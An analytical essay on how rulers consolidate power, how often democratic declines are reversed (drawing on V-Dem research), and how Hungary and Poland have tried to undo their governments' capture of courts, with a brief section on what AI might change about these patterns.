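Past consolidations have taken anywhere from a few months to almost two decades. In the six cases below, two rulers seized power by force (Russia and Egypt), two were legally appointed with party militias behind them (Germany and Italy), and two were elected incumbents (Venezuela and Turkey). An effective domestic check is a person or institution inside the country with a realistic chance of removing or overruling the ruler. For each case, the table lists any checks that survived and gives the date when the last of the others fell, though historians could defend other dates.

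| Country | Start | Last check to fall | Time taken | Check that survived |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Germany | January 30, 1933 | President Hindenburg's power to dismiss Hitler, August 2, 1934 | 18 months | None in law, though some officers later plotted |
| Italy | October 1922 | Legal opposition parties, November 1926 | 4 years | The king's power to dismiss Mussolini |
| Russia | November 7, 1917 | The White armies, November 1920 | 3 years | Rivals within the Bolshevik leadership |
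| Egypt | July 3, 2013 | The Muslim Brotherhood as an organized opposition, December 2013 | 6 months | The army |
| Venezuela | February 2, 1999 | The opposition-led National Assembly, August 2017 | 18 and a half years | The army |
| Turkey | July 15, 2016 | Parliament's control over the government, July 2018 | 2 years | National elections, at least until 2023 |

When President Paul von Hindenburg made Adolf Hitler chancellor of Germany, only three members of the cabinet, including Hitler, were Nazis. Four weeks later, the day after a fire gutted the parliament building, Hindenburg signed an emergency decree that suspended civil liberties and let the police hold people without charge. On March 23, parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let the cabinet make laws without parliament. The police had already arrested the Communist deputies or driven them into hiding, and only the Social Democrats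 voted against the act. By July 14, the Nazis were the only legal party.

The remaining checks on Hitler were Hindenburg and the army. The generals feared the SA, the Nazi party's militia, because its leader wanted it to take over the army's role. On June 30, 1934, Hitler's SS and police began killing the SA's leaders and several conservative critics. When Hindenburg died on August 2, Hitler merged the presidency with his own office, and soldiers swore an oath to him personally the same day.

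Benito Mussolini took longer. King Victor Emmanuel III refused to declare martial law against the fascist March on Rome and made Mussolini prime minister, although his party held about 35 of 535 seats. A 1923 law promised two-thirds of the seats to the largest list if it won at least a quarter of the vote, and Mussolini's list won the election of April 1924. Two months later, fascists murdered the socialist deputy Giacomo Matteotti, and Mussolini might well have fallen that year. Opposition deputies walked out of parliament, hoping the king would dismiss him, but the king did nothing. Mussolini banned the opposition parties in November 1926. He never abolished the king's power to dismiss him, and the king used it in July 1943, two weeks after the Allies landed in Sicily.

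After the Bolsheviks seized power in Russia, they won about a quarter of the vote in the election for a Constituent Assembly. They shut the assembly down in January 1918 after it had sat for one day, closing the legal route to removing them ten weeks after they took power. Defeating the White armies took three years, and the Bolsheviks still had to put down large revolts by sailors and peasants in 1921. Even then, power belonged to the party rather than to one person, and Joseph Stalin needed most of the 1920s to defeat his rivals in the leadership.

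General Abdel Fattah el-Sisi already commanded Egypt's army when he removed President Mohamed Morsi. Security forces killed hundreds of Morsi's supporters in Cairo on August 14, 2013. By the end of December, a court had banned Morsi's movement, the Muslim Brotherhood, and the government had declared it a terrorist organization. Sisi turned to the army and the courts later, replacing the chief of staff in 2017 and the defense minister in 2018. Constitutional amendments in 2019 gave him more control over senior judges.

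Hugo Chávez was elected president of Venezuela and had a new constitution within his first year in office. Officers and business leaders removed him in April 2002, but loyal soldiers and crowds brought him back two days later. After a strike at the state oil company, he dismissed about 18,000 of its employees, and in 2004 his allies enlarged the supreme court from 20 judges to 32. The opposition still won two-thirds of the seats in the National Assembly in 2015, after Chávez had died and Nicolás Maduro had become president. The supreme court blocked the assembly's laws, and in August 2017 a new pro-government body took over the assembly's powers.

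Recep Tayyip Erdoğan had led Turkey for thirteen years when part of the army tried to overthrow him in 2016. The next day, the council that supervises judges suspended more than 2,700 of them. During a two-year state of emergency, the government dismissed more than 125,000 public employees by decree and closed well over a hundred media outlets. In a 2017 referendum, a narrow majority approved a presidential system, which took effect in July 2018. Voters still had some power, as the opposition won Istanbul and Ankara in 2019 and Erdoğan needed a runoff to stay in office in 2023. In March 2025, the police arrested Istanbul's mayor, Erdoğan's strongest rival.

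### What took the time

Writing new laws took up very little of the time rulers needed to consolidate power. But laws only help a ruler if people carry them out, and in Germany most civil servants and judges did. The Nazis began dismissing Jewish officials and political opponents in April 1933, but they didn't have to rebuild the bureaucracy, which probably saved them years. Chávez met more resistance. In August 2002, a narrow majority of Venezuela's supreme court refused to put four officers on trial for the coup against him. He needed almost two more years to get a law that would let his allies outnumber those judges.

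Rulers were slow to win over the army unless they already led it, as Sisi did. Hitler had to choose between the army and his own militia. The Bolsheviks had to build an army while fighting several opposing armies. Although Chávez was a former paratrooper, some of his generals turned on him in his fourth year in power.

Elected rulers often have to wait for judges' terms or broadcasters' licenses to run out. Chávez took the main opposition television channel off the public airwaves in 2007 by not renewing its license. Erdoğan's government could close media outlets by decree because it had emergency powers after the failed coup. He had started to weaken the army and the courts long before the coup, so one could also date the start of Turkey's consolidation to 2003, which would make it fifteen years long.

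Luck also affected how fast rulers consolidated power. Hindenburg was 85 when he appointed Hitler, and his death ended a check that Hitler might have struggled to remove himself. Victor Emmanuel was 52 when he appointed Mussolini, and he outlasted the regime.

### Seizures by force and erosion from office

The Bolsheviks and Sisi suppressed their legal opponents within weeks or months. Elected rulers took longer because their authority depended on winning elections, which they kept holding and sometimes lost. Chávez lost a referendum in his ninth year, and Orbán lost office in his sixteenth. Opponents of an elected ruler can usually expect several more chances at the polls, though often on worse terms each time.

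*Electoral Reversals* (Goemans and Marinov, 2011) found that the vast majority of successful coups before 1990 installed a leader durably, whereas most later ones led to competitive elections. It argues that international pressure was crucial to whether elections followed soon after a coup.

Estimates of how long coup-makers last depend on which of them a study counts. Many studies use the dataset from Powell and Thyne's *Global instances of coups from 1950 to 2010* (2011), which counts a coup as successful if its makers hold power for at least seven days. *Power Acquisition and Leadership Survival*, a 2024 draft, reported that leaders installed by a coup lasted 5.4 years on average, compared with 10.8 years for incumbents who unlawfully extended their own terms. The final version left out anyone who had lasted less than six months, and it no longer attributed the gap to the way leaders gained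 power. In a simple model, coup-installed leaders had a 77 percent higher risk of ouster than leaders who took office by regular means. When the model also accounted for yearly changes in the economy and in political violence, the difference fell to 26 percent, which could easily be due to chance.

### How the risk of removal changes with time

The longer rulers stay in office, the less likely they usually are to lose power in a given period. Bienen and van de Walle (1989), in *Time and Power in Africa*, estimated this risk for African leaders and found that its best predictor was how long a leader had already ruled. The characteristics of the leader or the country made little difference.

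Sudduth and Bell (2018), in *The Rise Predicts the Fall*, studied 773 leaders who took over non-democratic governments between 1950 and 2016. For each year in office, they estimated a leader's chances of staying, resigning, dying naturally, or being removed by outsiders who overthrew the regime, by insiders, or by an assassin or a foreign power. They estimated that leaders who had overthrown a whole regime, whether through rebellion, mass protest or a coup that changed the system, were three to five times less likely to be forced out than leaders who rose through an irregular reshuffle of the old regime. They argue that an overthrow proves the new ruler's strength, which discourages rivals.

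This protection worked only against outsiders who would have to defeat the ruler's supporters, and it faded after eight or nine years. For leaders who had overthrown a regime, the coefficients imply that each doubling of time in office raised the odds of overthrow by outsiders by about 55 percent and lowered the odds of removal by insiders by about 30 percent.

Coup-makers seem to use their early safety to weaken the people who could remove them later. Sudduth (2016), in *Strategic Logic of Elite Purges in Dictatorships*, collected news reports of military purges under 438 leaders in 111 authoritarian countries between 1969 and 2003. Dictators who had come to power in a coup were less likely than others to lose power to another coup for about their first three years, and more likely to purge officers for about their first six. The purges often hit people who had helped the new ruler, since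 the result holds even without counting purges of officers close to the previous government. Dictators who came to power in other ways faced their highest coup risk at the start and purged least then.

Sudduth explains the timing with a game between a ruler and the officers who might stage a coup. Let p1 be the chance that their coup would succeed now, and p2 the chance that it would succeed later if the ruler left them alone. A purge of size c reduces the later chance to p2/(1 + c). The officers will put up with the purge as long as that is no lower than p1, so the largest purge the ruler can get away with is

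c = p2/p1 − 1

Suppose a coup by officers would have a 10 percent chance of success just after a ruler takes power and a 30 percent chance a few years later. The ruler can purge officers until the later chance falls to 10 percent without giving them a reason to strike early. But if the officers are already at full strength, any purge gives them a reason to act at once. In October 1999, Pakistan's prime minister, Nawaz Sharif, dismissed his army chief, Pervez Musharraf, while Musharraf was abroad. The army arrested Sharif and took over within 17 hours.

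Svolik, in *Power sharing and leadership dynamics in authoritarian regimes*, explains consolidation differently. He distinguishes "contested" dictatorships, where the ruler's allies can still credibly threaten a coup, from "established" ones, where they no longer can. In his account, rulers can move from the first to the second because their allies can't clearly see each small power grab. Sudduth objects that purges are usually public. Saddam Hussein, for instance, typically announced the names of officers he suspected of disloyalty in front of their colleagues. The two accounts may describe different steps in consolidation, since a change to a budget or a chain of command is much easier to hide than the arrest of a general.

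### How rulers make power personal

Geddes, Wright and Frantz also measure how much power a dictator has taken from the party or army behind the regime. Their index of personal rule combines eight indicators. Four cover parties and civilian offices, including whether the ruler controls appointments to the party's executive committee. The other four cover the security forces, including whether the ruler has created a new armed unit loyal to himself and whether he imprisons officers without a fair trial.

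Escribà-Folch and Timoneda, in *Personalism in Dictatorships*, used these data to follow rulers through their time in office. On average, rulers' personal control grew quickly in the first years and more slowly after about twenty. New dictators concentrated more on the military than on the party. The average leader lasted 8.81 years and the median leader five, so the slowdown after about twenty years describes only the minority who stayed in power unusually long.

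Rulers' power can also jump suddenly, which the average doesn't show. Escribà-Folch and Timoneda cite research showing that failed coups give rulers a reason and an opportunity to take more power. After the 1969 coup in Libya, Muammar Gaddafi shared power with eleven other officers on a ruling council. When some of them tried to overthrow him in 1975, he cut the council to five members, and two years later he abolished it. Turkey followed a similar course after its failed coup in 2016, although Erdoğan was an elected president.

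### What the record leaves out

All six rulers or parties in the table survived their early years, so they are a poor guide to how often rapid consolidation works. Pedro Carmona, the businessman whom Venezuelan officers installed in April 2002, tried to move faster than any of them. On his first full day he dissolved the National Assembly and dismissed the supreme court, and he was out of office the next day. Wolfgang Kapp's coup in Berlin in March 1920 lasted about four days before a general strike and uncooperative officials defeated it. Yoon's martial law in South Korea lasted six hours. Moving fast may help a ruler who already has the army's support, but without that support it can unite opponents against him.

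Selection may also account for part of the falling hazard, as weak rulers drop out. Gallego and Pitchik (2003), in *An Economic Theory of Leadership Turnover*, show how this could happen with coups. In their model, a dictator spends money to keep a small group of "kingmakers" content, and export prices rise and fall at random. This costs more when prices are low, and below a certain price the dictator gives up and the kingmakers stage a coup. Abler dictators can survive lower prices, so long-ruling dictators tend to be abler. If an observer knows the worst shock a dictator has survived, the dictator's years in office don't help further to predict a coup.

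Bienen and van de Walle found that leaders' characteristics mattered little, but this doesn't rule out selection, in which weak rulers drop out early, since political skill is much harder to measure than age. Sudduth and Bell's results are harder to explain by selection alone. Selection should tend to lower every risk, yet the risk of overthrow by outsiders rose for leaders who had taken power by force, perhaps because they lost some of their original supporters. The risk from insiders may have fallen because purges made the surviving rulers safer, or because rulers who were bad at managing their allies lost power early. Sudduth's evidence can't show which, because it concerns when rulers purge rather than how much safer a purge makes them.

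## How often have slides into autocracy been reversed, and did the reversals last?

Many rulers never finish consolidating power, because their country turns back toward democracy first. About half of the declines in democracy since 1900 that have ended were followed by a recovery within a few years. But democracy soon declined again after most of the recent recoveries, and researchers disagree about how reassuring the recoveries are.

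### How researchers identify a U-turn

V-Dem researchers call a decline in democracy followed by a linked recovery a U-turn. *When Autocratization is Reversed*, a working paper by Nord, Angiolillo and colleagues (2024), treats the two as linked if the recovery begins no more than five years after the decline's last year. It uses V-Dem's usual threshold for autocratization, a total fall of 0.1 in a country's electoral democracy score. The decline ends when the score rises by 0.03 in one year or by 0.1 over five years, or when it has barely moved for five years. Periods of democratization follow the same rules in the other direction.

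Nord and colleagues want to include only recoveries that were reactions to the decline, for example when citizens organized against it. They concede they can't document this causal link for every case, so they use the five-year limit as a proxy.

Argentina's score, for example, was 0.49 in 1962. A coup that year brought it down to 0.27, and new elections raised it to 0.51 by 1964, so this counts as a U-turn. The list includes five Argentine episodes between 1930 and 1974, four of which were followed by a new decline within two years. Argentina's lasting recovery, which followed the military dictatorship of 1976 to 1983, isn't on the list because it began six years after the decline ended.

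### How many declines turned around

A revised version of the paper, *When autocratization is reversed*, appeared in a journal in 2025 with one more year of data and slightly different results.

| | Working paper (2024) | Published article (2025) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Period | 1900–2022 | 1900–2023 |
| U-turns | 98 | 102 |
| Share of declines that became U-turns | 48% | 52% |
| The same share in the last 30 years | 70% | 73% |
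| U-turns that restored or improved the original score | 93% | 90% |

V-Dem recalculates its scores for all past years whenever it updates the data, so old episodes can appear or disappear. The working paper has 204 completed declines, while slides that Marina Nord presented in November 2025 have 198.

The working paper also breaks the average U-turn into phases. The decline lasted 2.9 years, the score then stayed low for 2.4 years, and the recovery took another 3.7. Recovery thus began about five years after the decline started. Including the years when the score stayed low, getting back to the original level took about twice as long as the decline.

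The 98 U-turns in the working paper took place in 65 countries, and 44 of them began in democracies. In 39 of those 44, the country stopped being a democracy before it recovered, and almost all became democracies again. But the sample includes only declines that were reversed, so it can't be used to estimate how often countries recover from a breakdown. V-Dem Institute's *U-turns*, a 2025 policy brief by Nord and Staffan Lindberg, gives a better estimate of the recovery rate. Since 1994, democracy had broken down in 41 of the 49 declines that began in democracies and had a known outcome, and a U-turn restored it in 54 percent of those breakdowns.

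The overall share of 70 percent or more for the last 30 years is probably too high because it leaves out declines that were still going on, and there were 40 of these at the end of 2022. If none of these were ever reversed, the working paper's figure for the recent period would drop from 70 percent to 37 percent. That assumption is too pessimistic, but the rules for counting declines do pick up quick reversals first. A rise of 0.03 in a single year ends a decline, while a country that settles into stable autocracy has to stay flat for five years before its decline counts as complete.

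The label "restored" also overstates some of these recoveries. It covers any country that ended within 0.1 of its starting score, so a restored country could still have a net loss almost large enough to count as autocratizing. The electoral score covers elections and the freedoms of expression and association, but not the independence of the courts, which V-Dem measures separately. A country can therefore complete a U-turn while the former ruler's judges are still in place.

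### Whether the recoveries lasted

*The Myth of Democratic Resilience* (Bianchi, Cheeseman and Cyr, 2025) argues that V-Dem's figures make democracy look much sturdier than it is. Of the 68 U-turns in the working paper that ended near their starting score, 36 took place in countries that were not democracies at the start or the end. Kuwait, for example, is listed for 1986 to 1993, which includes the Iraqi invasion. It regained its earlier score after liberation, but the emir still ruled.

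Bianchi and colleagues then looked at U-turns that did return a country to democracy. They counted a recovery as lasting if the country's score fell by no more than 0.05 over the next five years. Most recoveries before 1994 passed this test, but almost 90 percent of later ones failed. The only later recoveries to pass were those of Malawi and Mali, and neither country still counted as a democracy by the sixth year.

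The counts in their accepted manuscript don't quite match its percentages. It reports that 81.8 percent of 19 recoveries before 1994 lasted, but no whole number out of 19 gives that percentage. It also reports that two of 21 recoveries after 1994 lasted, or 10.5 percent, which would be correct for 19 cases but not 21. Five of the 21 ended in 2022, the last year of the dataset, so it was too early to judge them. Without those five, 14 of 16 failed, or 88 percent. The failure rate for recent recoveries therefore stays close to the manuscript's figure, but the rate for earlier ones remains uncertain.

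A more serious problem is that the two sets of rules interact. V-Dem often ends a recovery because the score has just fallen by 0.03 or more in a year. By then the country has already used up over half of the 0.05 fall that Bianchi and colleagues allow, so many recoveries start the test close to failing. This makes the failure rate higher than it would be if they started counting at a random date. But it can't explain why recoveries before 1994 did so much better, because the same rules applied to them.

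Some of that difference may come from which countries recovered. The earlier U-turns include Denmark, Norway and the Netherlands, which got their governments back when Germany lost the Second World War. Their own politicians had not dismantled democracy, and most of their institutions could resume work. That differs from rebuilding after an elected president has spent years filling the courts and the civil service with loyalists.

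A failed recovery can also be fairly mild. The Maldives' score began to fall again after an election in 2023, and critics accused the new government of suppressing dissent and removing top judges. But V-Dem still classed the country as a democracy in 2025, with a score well above the level from which it had recovered. Malawi's recovery failed in its sixth year by the standard of Bianchi and colleagues, but the journal that published their article, the Journal of Democracy, had also published "Why Malawi's Democracy Endures" in 2024. Countries with middling scores can move in and out of the democratic category without much change in who holds power.

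### Why recoveries fade

Bianchi and colleagues name three causes, based on a review of 30 cases. The first is holdovers from the old regime, like Maro's judges in Velmara. Rulers create holdovers by putting loyalists in important offices, passing laws that are hard to repeal, and sometimes breaking the rules, as Poland's former governing party did when it packed the country's constitutional court. Removing holdovers lawfully can take years, and meanwhile they can block other reforms. A new government that ignores the law to remove them faster gives the next ruler a precedent for doing the same.

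Sri Lanka's voters removed President Mahinda Rajapaksa in 2015 after ten years in which he had weakened the courts and repressed journalists. His successor, Maithripala Sirisena, promised to limit the president's powers and restore independent institutions, but many of them were still full of Rajapaksa's loyalists. Sirisena's coalition also fell apart, and in 2018 he dismissed his prime minister and gave the job to Rajapaksa. The appointment did not last, but Rajapaksa's brother Gotabaya won the presidency in 2019.

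Sri Lanka's recovery seemed to have failed by 2019, but during an economic crisis in 2022, mass protests drove Gotabaya Rajapaksa from office and out of the country. In 2024, voters elected a president from outside the traditional parties. By 2025, Sri Lanka had its highest democracy score ever, according to Nord and colleagues' *Democracy Report 2026*. The holdovers slowed the first recovery and helped the Rajapaksa family return, but they didn't prevent a second recovery.

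The second cause is that winners often want to keep the powers they inherit. In Zambia, President Edgar Lungu's government had jailed the opposition leader Hakainde Hichilema on treason charges. Hichilema defeated Lungu in 2021, with help from civil society groups that worked to keep the election credible. His government made it legal to criticize the president, but the economy stayed weak and people grew frustrated. The government then stopped opposition parties from organizing and brought in an intrusive cybercrime law. Zambia had become a democracy again by 2022, but by 2025 V-Dem classed it as an autocracy that holds elections.

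What happened in Zambia can be explained without loyalists of the old regime. Hichilema had suffered under the powers of the presidency but found them useful once he held them. Peru's Congress behaved similarly. In 2022 it stopped a self-coup by President Pedro Castillo, who had tried to dissolve it and rule by decree. This preserved Congress as a check on the president, but its members then used its power for themselves, bringing the constitutional court and other independent bodies under their influence and shielding themselves from corruption investigations.

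Even people who sincerely defend democracy can create powers that outlast the threat. Godoy and Perovano (2026), in *Brazil in the V-Dem Democracy Report 2026*, describe how Brazil's supreme court opened investigations into disinformation and attacks on democratic institutions without a request from prosecutors. They worry that these methods will remain available now that the emergency has passed. In their view, Brazil has recovered its earlier institutions without changing what made them vulnerable.

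The third cause is that the world has become less favorable to democracy. Several Western governments have cut funding for democracy abroad, and they hesitate to criticize rigged elections for fear of pushing countries toward China or Russia, which offer other sources of aid. Russia has also spent heavily on disinformation in elections such as Moldova's in 2024. Many voters have lost faith in democracy too. In Latin America, support for it fell by 15 percent in thirteen years.

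Only the last of the three causes clearly arose after 1994, since holdovers and ambitious winners existed long before then. But its timing fits poorly, because foreign funding for democracy still exceeded $10 billion a year in 2015, and later cuts can't explain recoveries that had already failed by then. Recent U-turns also happened in different kinds of countries from earlier ones, and Bianchi and colleagues don't separate the effect of that difference from the effect of harsher international conditions.

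### U-turns in the 2026 report

Nord and colleagues counted 18 democratizing countries in 2025. Ten of these were U-turns, in which democratization follows a slide toward autocracy. Botswana, Brazil, Guatemala, Lesotho and Poland turned around before democracy broke down. Bolivia, Mauritius and Zambia restored democracy after it broke down, although Zambia has since lost it again and only technically remains on the list. Benin and Thailand were still autocracies.

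Ecuador, the Maldives and Tunisia dropped off the list of U-turns that year. Tunisia's president, Kais Saied, had carried out a self-coup in 2021. The country then counted as a U-turn because its score rose when it held elections again, even though Saied kept nearly all the power he had seized. He had designed the elections to legitimize his rule, and most parties boycotted them.

The report cites the article by Bianchi and colleagues in a footnote but doesn't address its argument. It does offer Zambia as an example of how fragile U-turns can be. It also documents the opposite pattern: of the 44 countries that were autocratizing in 2025, 20 had started to democratize and then declined again within five years.

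### Why five years is not a deadline

The definition counts only recoveries that begin within five years of the end of a decline, so the average wait had to be short. The average of about five years therefore can't show when it becomes too late to undo a concentration of power. V-Dem's policy brief comes close to treating it as that limit when it urges people to act within one electoral cycle, or four to six years, though acting early is sensible advice.

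Nord and colleagues chose the five-year limit because most countries hold an election at least that often, and they call the choice arbitrary. Their appendix lists how long it took for recovery to begin in each of the 98 U-turns. If the chance to recover ended around the fifth year, recoveries should become rare as that year approaches. For each year, the last column below shows the recoveries that began as a share of the completed declines that had not yet turned around, starting from all 204.

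| Years between the end of the decline and the start of recovery | U-turns | Rough chance that recovery starts that year |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38 | 19% |
| 2 | 22 | 13% |
| 3 | 14 | 10% |
| 4 | 13 | 10% |
| 5 | 11 | 9% |
| 6 or more | None, by definition | Not measured |

The chance falls over the first three years and then hardly changes. Selection may again explain some of the early fall. The percentages are approximate, because a few countries may have begun recoveries too small to count, but they give no reason to think the fifth year is special.

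Many countries also recovered after much longer waits. The working paper counts 410 periods of democratization since 1900, most of which were not part of a U-turn. Ghana, for instance, began to democratize in 1992, more than ten years after the coup that brought Jerry Rawlings to power. A country whose decline never became a U-turn may therefore still have recovered a decade or a generation later.

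The V-Dem Institute brief makes the stronger claim that reversing a decline becomes "close to impossible" after ten years. It reports that no democracy, with the possible exception of Bolivia, had broken down and fully recovered after a decline of more than a decade. This is some evidence that slow erosion is hard to undo. In the seven U-turns that ended well below their starting score, the decline had lasted 5.6 years on average, about twice as long as usual. But declines of over ten years are uncommon, and several were still under way when Nord and Lindberg wrote. Hungary, where voters removed Orbán after sixteen years, could become a counterexample.

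### Applying the record to AI

Every ruler in these data depended on human soldiers, police and officials. Under those conditions, a ruler who had broken democracy could often still be removed years later. This should make us sceptical of anyone who declares a country lost soon after a power grab, even if AI played a small part in it.

The record is much weaker evidence about a ruler who no longer needs human cooperation. According to the V-Dem Institute brief, the integrity of elections played a role in almost half of the U-turns between 2000 and 2023, and large protests and broad opposition coalitions helped in many others. If AI made these ineffective, past recovery rates would greatly overstate the chance of recovery. Recoveries brought about from outside, such as the liberation of Kuwait, would be more relevant if other states could still defeat the ruler.

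AI could also let a ruler consolidate power faster than in past cases, while opponents who rely on elections would usually still have to wait for the next one. A ruler who finished in one year instead of six might never have to face a fair election, even if the country's voters, courts and parties were as strong as those that achieved U-turns in the past.

The regimes that most resemble permanent rule are also missing from the U-turn data. A U-turn requires a country's score to fall by at least 0.1 first, and Nord and colleagues point out that the scores of North Korea and Eritrea were never high enough to fall that far. One family has ruled North Korea since 1948, but its survival doesn't lower the share of declines that became U-turns.

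## What do Hungary and Poland show about late reversal and slow outside pressure?

Hungary and Poland are the two European Union (EU) members where elected governments went furthest in removing the checks on their own power, and voters in both later removed those governments. Orbán's party, Fidesz, had ruled Hungary for sixteen years, and Law and Justice had ruled Poland for eight. By December 2026, the new Hungarian government had dismantled more of the old system in seven months than the Polish one had in three years, mainly because it had won a larger share of the seats in parliament.

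### How Fidesz used a two-thirds majority

In April 2010, Fidesz and a small ally won 53 percent of the vote and 263 of the 386 seats in parliament, just over the two-thirds they needed to rewrite the constitution on their own. A year earlier, according to Szelényi (2026) in *Orbán Is Gone, but His State Machine Remains*, Orbán had told supporters that holding power took money, ideology and votes. By her account, Hungary's democratic constitutional order fell apart within three years of his victory.

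Fidesz targeted the courts early. When the Constitutional Court struck down a retroactive tax in October 2010, parliament took away the court's power to review most tax and budget laws. Fidesz also gave itself sole power to choose new constitutional judges, expanded the court from eleven seats to fifteen, and lengthened terms from nine years to twelve. By 2013, its appointees were a majority of the court. In the ordinary courts, it cut the retirement age from 70 to 62, which pushed out more than 200 judges in a year, many of them in senior posts.

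Hungary's governing parties passed a new constitution in April 2011, and it took effect the following January. It reserved many subjects for "cardinal laws", which only a two-thirds majority can change. Fidesz also gave its nominees long terms, such as nine years for the prosecutor general and the members of the council that regulates broadcasters. Business owners friendly to Fidesz bought private media, and in 2018 they handed more than 400 outlets to one foundation.

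A new electoral law cut parliament to 199 seats, with 106 of them elected from districts that Fidesz had drawn, and gave extra list seats to parties that won districts by wide margins. In 2014, Fidesz won 45 percent of the vote and 133 seats, the minimum it needed to keep its two-thirds majority.

### How Law and Justice captured a court without one

In October 2015, Law and Justice won 235 of the 460 seats in the Sejm, Poland's lower house, which gave it a majority but left it far short of the two-thirds needed to change the constitution. Since the party couldn't rewrite the constitution, it took over the court that interprets it.

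The previous parliament gave Law and Justice an opening by choosing five new judges for the fifteen-member Constitutional Tribunal shortly before the election, although two of the seats would not fall vacant until after the new parliament met. President Andrzej Duda, who came from Law and Justice, refused to swear in any of the five. The new Sejm elected five judges of its own, and Duda swore in four of them on the night of December 2. The next day, the Tribunal ruled that three of the original five had been validly elected. The government ignored the ruling, refused to publish later ones it disliked, and passed a series of laws to slow the Tribunal down. The term of the Tribunal's president ended in December 2016 and a judge favored by the party took over, completing the capture in a little over a year.

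With the Tribunal on its side, Law and Justice could pass laws that an independent court would probably have struck down. From 2018, the Sejm chose most members of the National Council of the Judiciary, the body that nominates judges, and the new council filled or upgraded more than 2,000 judicial posts. Fidesz had mostly changed the rules before it acted. Law and Justice broke them, which made its appointments easier to challenge in law, but its successors still needed someone with the authority to undo them.

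### What the EU could do about it

In an infringement case, the European Commission, the EU's executive, accuses a country of breaking a specific EU law. It sends a formal letter, then a reasoned opinion, and then sues in the EU's Court of Justice. The court can order the country to suspend a law during the case, and it can fine a country that disobeys. But such cases deal with one law at a time. In 2012, the court ruled that Hungary had illegally discriminated by age when it lowered the retirement age for judges. Hungary changed the law and offered compensation, but few of the judges got their senior posts back, because other people now held them.

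Article 7 of the EU treaty is meant for a general breakdown and has three steps. First, four-fifths of the member governments can declare a clear risk of a serious breach of the EU's values. Second, the national leaders can declare a serious and persistent breach if all of them except the accused country's leader agree. Third, the other governments can suspend the country's voting rights by a reinforced majority (72 percent of them, representing 65 percent of their combined population). While Orbán governed Hungary and Law and Justice governed Poland, each promised to veto the second step if it was used against the other. The governments never voted on the first step in either case.

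The EU adopted a third instrument, the conditionality regulation, in December 2020. It lets the EU withhold money when breaches of the rule of law threaten the EU budget. The Commission notifies the country, considers its reply and proposes measures. Member governments then decide on the measures by qualified majority (55 percent of countries with 65 percent of the population), so one ally can't block them. The regulation covers rigged public contracts and prosecutors who ignore fraud, but the EU can't use it to punish a government merely for taking over a broadcaster. Hungary and Poland accepted the regulation only after EU leaders agreed that the Commission would hold off on using it while the two countries challenged it in court. They lost in February 2022. That April, two days after Orbán won his fourth election in a row, the Commission announced that it would use the regulation against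 Hungary.

| Instrument and case | Trigger | Decision | Effect |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Infringement, Hungarian judges' retirement age | January 2012 | Judgment in November 2012 | New law in 2013, but few judges regained senior posts |
| Infringement, Polish Supreme Court retirements | July 2018 | Interim order in October 2018 | Poland reinstated the judges by the end of the year |
| Infringement, Polish disciplinary rules for judges | April 2020 | Fine of €1 million a day in October 2021 | Poland replaced the disciplinary chamber with a similar body in 2022 |
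| Article 7, Poland | December 2017 | None | The Commission ended the case in May 2024 |
| Article 7, Hungary | September 2018 | None | Still open in late November 2026 |
| Conditionality regulation, Hungary | April 2022 | December 2022 | Suspension of €6.3 billion until October 2026 |

How long it took before a breach cost either government serious money depends on which breach is counted as the first. For Hungary, a good candidate is the removal of András Baka, the chief justice, who had criticized the judicial reforms. The government ended his term more than three years early, on January 1, 2012. ABC News' *Hungary's Parliament taps András Baka as president as part of Orbán-era purge* (2026) recounts that the European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2014 that this had violated his rights and was linked to his criticism. Almost eleven years passed between his removal and the suspension of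 funds on December 15, 2022. For Poland, just under six years passed between the night Duda swore in the disputed judges and the daily fine.

Most of the delay in Hungary's case came before the EU had a usable instrument. Nine of the eleven years passed before the conditionality regulation took effect. The Commission took another sixteen months to trigger it, and the decision followed less than eight months later. One could also date the first cost to 2021, when other countries began receiving money from the EU's pandemic recovery fund and Hungary and Poland did not. That would shorten the lag to about nine and a half years for Hungary and five and a half for Poland. By either date, both governments had long since captured their constitutional courts, so the pressure could only help people who still had some other way to remove those governments.

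The EU also eased its pressure in December 2023, when the Commission decided that a judicial reform had met its conditions and released €10.2 billion to Orbán's government. Portfolio's *European Commission unblocks €10.2 billion of cohesion funds for Hungary* (2023) noted that the decision came the day before a summit at which Hungary had tied its votes on Ukraine to its EU money. The Commission presented the decision as a purely legal assessment, but a government that can veto decisions on other subjects can use that veto to bargain, and Orbán did so openly.

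### Poland since 2023

In October 2023, a record 74 percent of Polish voters turned out. Law and Justice still came first, but three opposition groups together won 248 seats, and Donald Tusk became prime minister in December. Overriding a presidential veto takes three-fifths of the Sejm, or 276 votes if everyone is present, so Tusk's coalition was 28 votes short.

Duda had more than a year and a half left in office. He vetoed bills and sent Tusk's reforms of the judicial council and the Tribunal to the Tribunal itself, which let the holdover judges rule on their own replacement. The coalition expected to win the presidency in 2025 and then pass the reforms, but Karol Nawrocki, whom Law and Justice supported, won with 50.9 percent of the vote.

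Nawrocki has used the veto far more than Duda did. Rzeczpospolita's *Co wetowali polscy prezydenci?* (2025) counted 20 vetoes in his first five months, already more than Duda had issued in ten years. By July 2026 he had signed 245 bills and vetoed 41, or about one in seven, according to Money.pl's *"Nazywają mnie wetomatem"* ("They call me a veto machine", 2026). On November 30, he vetoed a bill to settle the status of the judges appointed through the judicial council since 2018. He said the bill was another step in the wrong direction and didn't fit the principles of judicial impartiality and independence, according to *Rządowe zmiany w sądach zawetowane* (2026) in the conservative outlet PCH24.pl.

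The fight over the Tribunal now resembles the one in 2015. The Sejm elected new judges in 2026, and Nawrocki refused to receive their oaths, as Duda had. *The Oath "Towards" the President and the Suspension of the Chief Justice* (Jaraczewski, 2026) describes the oath as a largely ceremonial act that completes a judge's election. In October, the Venice Commission, which advises European states on constitutional law, published an opinion on the oath. *Bitwa o TK* (Siedlecka, 2026) reports that one new judge, Maciej Berek, took his oath the next day in the way the opinion recommended. It adds that the recommendation isn't law but is a strong argument that his oath was valid. On October 30, amid protests and riots outside, a group of the new judges entered the Tribunal's building, and one of them suspended its president and vice-president for 30 days for obstructing the Tribunal's work.

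Three years after Law and Justice lost power, Poland still had no agreement on who its constitutional judges were. Holdovers are responsible for only part of the obstruction. Voters elected President Nawrocki a year and a half after removing his allies, and his constitutional veto is also a check on the government. His refusal to accept the judges' oaths is harder to defend, because it keeps judges whom parliament elected off the court.

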